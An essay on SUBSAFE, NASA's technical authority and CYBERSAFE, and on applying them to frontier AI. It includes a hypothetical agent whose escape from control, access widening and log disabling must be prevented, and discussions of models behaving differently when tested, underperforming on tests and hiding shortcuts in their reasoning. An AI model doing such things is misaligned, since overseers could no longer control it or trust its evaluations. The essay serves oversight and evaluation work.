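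Leveson's account also relies on insiders, including Cantrell, whom she thanks for information about the program. It describes a single success and doesn't compare SUBSAFE with similar organisations that lacked its features, or that had them and still suffered accidents. This makes it hard to know which features matter, and a company that copied them all might be copying several that have no effect.

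The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had one rough comparison for judging independent review. The Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre, checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch. Launches with its involvement failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The rockets and budgets presumably differed too, so the review explains only some unknown part of the gap.

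In her 2025 tutorial, Leveson still advises organisations to consider SUBSAFE's separation of powers and, at the least, to keep technical decisions independent of decisions about cost and schedule. But she warns against a "culture of paperwork", in which a separate safety group writes documents that have little effect on the design. She wants safety specialists to work inside engineering teams, with independent oversight as well.

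### NASA's independent technical authority

NASA's experience is the nearest thing to a test of whether the model works outside the Navy. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch, and managers had treated the strike as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the accident on the organisation as well as the foam. The shuttle program controlled both its engineering and its safety staff, and bought safety services out of its own budget. One official held four overlapping roles and in effect had to review his own work. Waivers were routine, and according to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had more than 3,000 at any time, for a little over 4,000 of its most critical components.

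The board held up SUBSAFE as one of three examples and recommended an independent authority over all technical requirements and waivers. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." At the October 2003 hearing where Sullivan testified, the committee's chairman said that NASA's early plans fell well short, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

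About a year later, NASA gave its chief engineer an active role in approving shuttle launches, with separate management and funding, as Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported. The chief engineer delegated authority to warrant holders, as in the Navy. Some were responsible for a system, such as the orbiter, and others for an engineering discipline. Headquarters paid them from a common pool, and none reported to a program manager. They had the same authority as the program manager on questions of human safety, and either side could take a dispute to headquarters. The warrant holders relied on "trusted agents", engineers around the agency who collected and analysed data for them.

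NASA asked Leveson's group at MIT to help assess the new authority. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) started from four ways the authority could fail: it could approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long, or reach a good decision that had no effect. The group applied these to each office involved and identified 250 specific risks.

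They then simulated the shuttle program 200 times, varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30% either way. In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time but slowly weakened as success made safety look like a solved problem. In the others, it gained influence quickly and then collapsed. Investigations piled up, overworked staff cut corners, and their poor fixes led to more problems. Accidents eventually brought more money for safety, but by then the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to use it, and they issued waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

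The share of successful runs depends on the group's equations and the range of assumptions it chose, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chance of success. The simulations are more useful for showing how the authority could fail. Waivers piled up only after risk had begun to climb, so counting them would give a late warning, while a growing backlog of investigations would give an earlier one. The group also suggested watching whether the best engineers still wanted to be warrant holders.

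It also found a gap in the authority's independence. The warrant holders had their own budget and chain of command, but the trusted agents still worked for the projects they reported on. Warrant holders could therefore depend on information from people under schedule pressure, even if they were free of it themselves.

### Why NASA soon reorganised it

In *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007) attributed the simulated collapses to conditions such as too few resources or no power over operational decisions. They added that NASA was changing so quickly that their model of the authority already needed updating.

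By then NASA was replacing the warrant holders. Michael Griffin had become Administrator in April 2005. After that July's shuttle flight, the first since the Columbia accident, he and the chief engineer moved technical authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres. Each project's chief engineer and the normal chain of command would exercise it. NASA wanted a department, rather than one person, to own each requirement, and wanted the engineers who did the work to hold the authority. It also had trouble settling who owned which requirements. In emails to staff in spring 2006, Griffin wrote that program managers could not change the requirements for safe operation, but that engineering departments did not own the requirements for what a mission should achieve.

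The change probably eased the bottleneck that the MIT group had worried about, and the group had suggested spreading technical decisions more widely. But it probably also made independence harder to maintain, because the engineers responsible for refusing a project now worked on it every day.

Griffin kept a version of the three-legged stool. Before a flight, the technical authority certified that the requirements would support safe operation, the program manager certified that the project had met them, and the safety staff certified that the manager had complied. All three ultimately reported to Griffin, who as Administrator could overrule any of them. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off. Griffin decided to launch because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle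 was damaged, and Discovery returned safely. Under the Navy's procedure, either objection would have stopped the certification until someone resolved it.

The separation has lasted. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe the later process as carrying out the board's recommendation, with separate authorities for engineering, safety, and health. In February 2017, the agency began reviewing whether the arrangement still met the board's intent (NASA, 2018).

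After losing Columbia, NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times without another loss before retiring it in 2011. This is very weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 flights without a loss is about two in three.

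## Applying SUBSAFE to frontier AI

Few people have argued in detail that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) should learn from SUBSAFE. The fullest case is in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, by Chloé Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI.

### The case for pass-or-fail guarantees

Touzet and her co-authors compare how people manage risk in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and find that all five fields combine two methods. One is to estimate how likely various accidents are. The other is to pick a severe accident and check whether the system would survive it, however unlikely that accident is. An airliner, for example, must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. SUBSAFE is their example of a program that relies mainly on the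 second method.

They conclude that AI needs both methods, and that developers should have to give pass-or-fail guarantees against the gravest harms. Developers can't give such guarantees for today's models, for three reasons. People use the models for almost anything, and new abilities appear unexpectedly, so nobody can write a complete list of accidents to test for. Models can also find ways around safety rules, so even a well-defined limit may not hold. And some catastrophes, such as people losing control of an AI system, can't be tested directly, and it is hard to know which warning signs to measure. All of this is harder because developers train a model on data instead of building it from parts they designed, so they can't inspect it piece by piece as a shipyard inspects a submarine.

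The paper therefore calls for urgent research into AI whose safety people can verify, through new designs with provable properties and better methods for seeing what happens inside existing models. It adds that guarantees may become necessary around the time ordinary testing stops working, because models will have outgrown the tests or will routinely underperform on them.

The three reasons are convincing, but the paper argues that the probability of some harms must be zero, which is a higher standard than SUBSAFE's "maximum reasonable assurance". A proof would also need an exact statement of what the model must never do, and it is hard to see how anyone would write one for "never help someone build a weapon". The research is worth funding, but companies don't need to wait for it, because the Navy's rules about who must sign and what counts as evidence would be useful even for a machine nobody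 fully understands.

The paper also gets two details of the submarine example wrong. It describes the "three-legged stool" as a way to keep design, control of materials, and fabrication and testing separately checkable. In Leveson's account and the Navy's, the legs are the program manager, the technical authority and the safety authority. A company that followed the paper's version could document all three areas well and still let one executive make every decision. The paper's example of probabilistic methods in submarine work is a study of battery fires on conventional submarines, but the US fleet is all nuclear and SUBSAFE doesn't cover fires. The broader point that submarine work uses probabilistic methods still holds, since NASA found American submarine designers using reliability predictions.

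### CYBERSAFE, the Navy's version for computers

The Navy itself has tried to apply SUBSAFE to computer systems. In 2015 it began to set up a program called CYBERSAFE and planned certification and functional audits like those for submarines. An instruction from the Department of the Navy (2016) called for "maximum reasonable assurance" that critical computer systems would survive and recover from an attack. The program covered only the systems that a mission depends on, for as long as they were in service. In a pilot, the Navy checked whether program managers could identify and certify the equipment that fell under the new rules.

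In October 2018, after hackers stole large amounts of sensitive data, the Navy Secretary ordered an independent review of the service's cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019), based on 85 interviews and 31 site visits, found that managers were applying CYBERSAFE unevenly, and that many lacked the training to do it well or didn't understand their authority. The 2016 instruction required the Navy and the Marine Corps to synchronise their programs, but they used different standards for audits and certification, even though Marines deploy on Navy ships.

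Waivers were a bigger problem. Some high-risk systems had received five or more formal waivers and were still connected to the Navy's network, according to a passage of the review quoted by Federal News Network. No single person was responsible for a system that didn't comply. A submarine that misses its inspections can lose its permission to dive, as USS Boise did, but the Navy let these systems keep running.

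The review covered all of the Navy's cybersecurity, so it can't show how much CYBERSAFE contributed to the problems. The program was also young, and SUBSAFE itself needed a major reform after two decades. Still, the Navy had borrowed the language, narrow scope and audits of its most successful safety program, and within a few years it was tolerating the kind of exceptions that SUBSAFE exists to prevent.

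Part of the explanation may be that an insecure computer system looks much like a secure one. Bayer and colleagues were struck that officers who had grown up running machines with dials and gauges had none for cybersecurity. They also noted that the Navy had responded slowly to repeated data breaches, whereas a crew rushes to its stations when the hull is breached. AI developers have a similar problem, because a dangerous model can look safe until something goes wrong.

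The review did praise one project that followed CYBERSAFE's standards, a system for getting new software onto ships within 24 hours. It runs the software on hardware the Navy has already approved, so a new program doesn't need new equipment.

### An illustration: one model, retrained after release

Imagine a company is about to release an AI agent that maintains software. The agent reads customers' code, changes it and runs it on their servers. The company plans to retrain the agent every few weeks.

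The company first has to decide which disaster it wants to prevent, as the Navy did with flooding. Suppose it chooses the agent escaping its operators' control. Two requirements could then match SUBSAFE's two goals. The agent must not be able to widen its own access or switch off the log of its actions, and staff must be able to stop it within a minute and undo its recent changes. The boundary would contain the access controls, the log, the stop mechanism, the backups and the model itself. Rude answers, ordinary bugs and criminals' use of the agent to write malware would fall outside it, though the malware problem is serious enough to need its own program.

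Good evidence about the stop mechanism is easy to get. Engineers would set the agent to work on a busy server, someone with no stake in the release would press the stop button, and everyone involved would sign the timed record. For evidence about the model, the company would keep full test transcripts as well as the scores, and an outside laboratory would repeat a random sample of the tests. The record would also include a digital fingerprint of the version tested, so an auditor could confirm that customers received the same one. An executive's estimate that an escape is a one-in-a-million event would not count as evidence.

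Suppose a competitor has just released a similar agent, and the product manager wants to launch on Monday. In the final test the agent took 90 seconds to stop. The manager can ask for an exception, but only the engineer responsible for the standard can grant it, and a safety officer has to agree that the evidence is complete. If either refuses, the company has to postpone the launch. Neither works for the manager or earns a bonus for launching on time.

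Six weeks after the release, the company retrains the agent to make it better with databases. The submarine comparison is strained here, because a mechanic can open one valve without changing the others, but training can change numbers throughout a model. The database update could therefore also affect how the agent responds when someone tries to stop it. Re-entry control would have to cover every retraining, however small, and each one would invalidate the model's earlier test results.

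Companies will be tempted to reuse the old results. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing did something similar with the 737 MAX, arguing to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well on a military tanker. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the airliner, Boeing didn't tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed.

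The evidence for the stop mechanism and the access controls would stay valid as long as nobody altered them. The company therefore has good reason to put as much of the protection as it can into ordinary software around the model, where engineers can test each part and then leave it unchanged. The Navy has the same aim in requiring that software never be able to take control of a Virginia-class submarine from its crew.

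The procedure would slow the company down. If the full set of tests takes ten days, the company can't retrain the agent every week, but a competitor with no such rule can.

### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose the retrained agent passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 – p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the agent fails less often than that. But a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 1,000 failures in a million tasks. The company would need about 3 million tests without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million.

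The Navy would need centuries of service to confirm a very low risk of losing a submarine, while an AI developer can test thousands of copies of a model at once. If each test costs $1, 3 million tests cost $3 million. A frontier developer can afford that, but it would have to pay again after each retraining.

The harder problem is that the calculation works only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real tasks are of a kind the testers didn't think of, and the agent fails at one in ten of those. It would fail 1,000 times in a million tasks, and running more of the existing tests would not reveal those failures. People who want the agent to misbehave will also look for such tasks.

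A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the AI testing group Apollo Research, describes joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. The toughness of a steel casting, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether an inspector is present, so the Navy can learn about the steel in a hull by testing a genuine sample. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, even 3 million clean results are little evidence of what it will do for customers.

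One possible remedy is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but training can make this evidence unreliable. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might stop taking shortcuts, or it might only stop mentioning them. An auditor who read only the reasoning couldn't tell which had happened.

Under SUBSAFE-style rules, a model's written reasoning should count as evidence only if the company can show that it didn't train the model to make that reasoning look good. A signed record of each training run would help a reviewer notice, before anyone relied on the results, that a penalty had been applied to the reasoning by mistake.

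### Who can stop a release today

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, which is like inspecting a submarine only once it is built, without checking the work at the foundry and the shipyard. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release.

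In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised to let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic was the first to start, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. Six METR staff now have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report.

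This is a real improvement on the terms METR had at OpenAI in June, but only Anthropic can stop a release. Anthropic has compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners answer to a regulator that can give the bank orders. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made this objection a month before the details came out, and added that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also pointed to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. SUBSAFE's auditors are also close to the people they audit, but their findings can keep a submarine in port.

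It is also unclear who should pay for evaluation. Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent of the companies they assess. Yet Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. NASA's shuttle program had a similar conflict of interest when it paid for its own safety services.

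OpenAI followed in November with a pilot for four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, during training and internal use as well as in tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

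OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers could mistake a clean report on a small part of the company for a clean report on the whole. OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

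Companies including Anthropic have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord. But when Anthropic announced its work with Accenture in September, it said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A SUBSAFE auditor, by contrast, has to tie each finding to a written requirement. A pledge to work with auditors also doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

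Evaluators without a veto can still have influence. A company that releases a model after METR has published a serious warning has to defend that choice in public, and some executives will prefer to wait. But this depends on the warning appearing before the release, and on the executives caring. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if the findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. Apollo has good reason to want embedded evaluation to succeed, so this concession is worth taking seriously.

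### Whether a law can create a safety culture

A sceptic could reply that a veto wouldn't help much either, because SUBSAFE works when people in the program believe in it, and no government can order a company to believe in something. Kroll and colleagues lend this objection some support, arguing that safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and organisations around a model. They warn against constant rushing, symbolic compliance, and audits and documents that become rituals. A company in a hurry could appoint a technical authority who never refuses anything, and CYBERSAFE shows that even the Navy can adopt the procedures without the discipline.

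But governments can mandate more than paperwork. A law could require a second signature from someone outside the product team and protect that person from dismissal. It could also make companies keep their raw test records and let an outside laboratory repeat the tests. If the law forbade a release until the evidence was complete, delay would cost the company money, which would give its managers a reason to produce good evidence early. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend senior safety posts, traceable processes and incentives for employees who criticise. A regulator could require the posts and processes and check that they exist.

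SUBSAFE's history suggests that rules can come before culture. The Navy imposed the program on shipyards that had been treating specifications as goals rather than requirements. The rules didn't prevent later complacency, but they gave the people who noticed it something definite to enforce. CYBERSAFE also had rules, but systems that broke them could stay connected. A law for frontier AI would face the same test the first time a company asked for a waiver for a popular model while a competitor was close behind.
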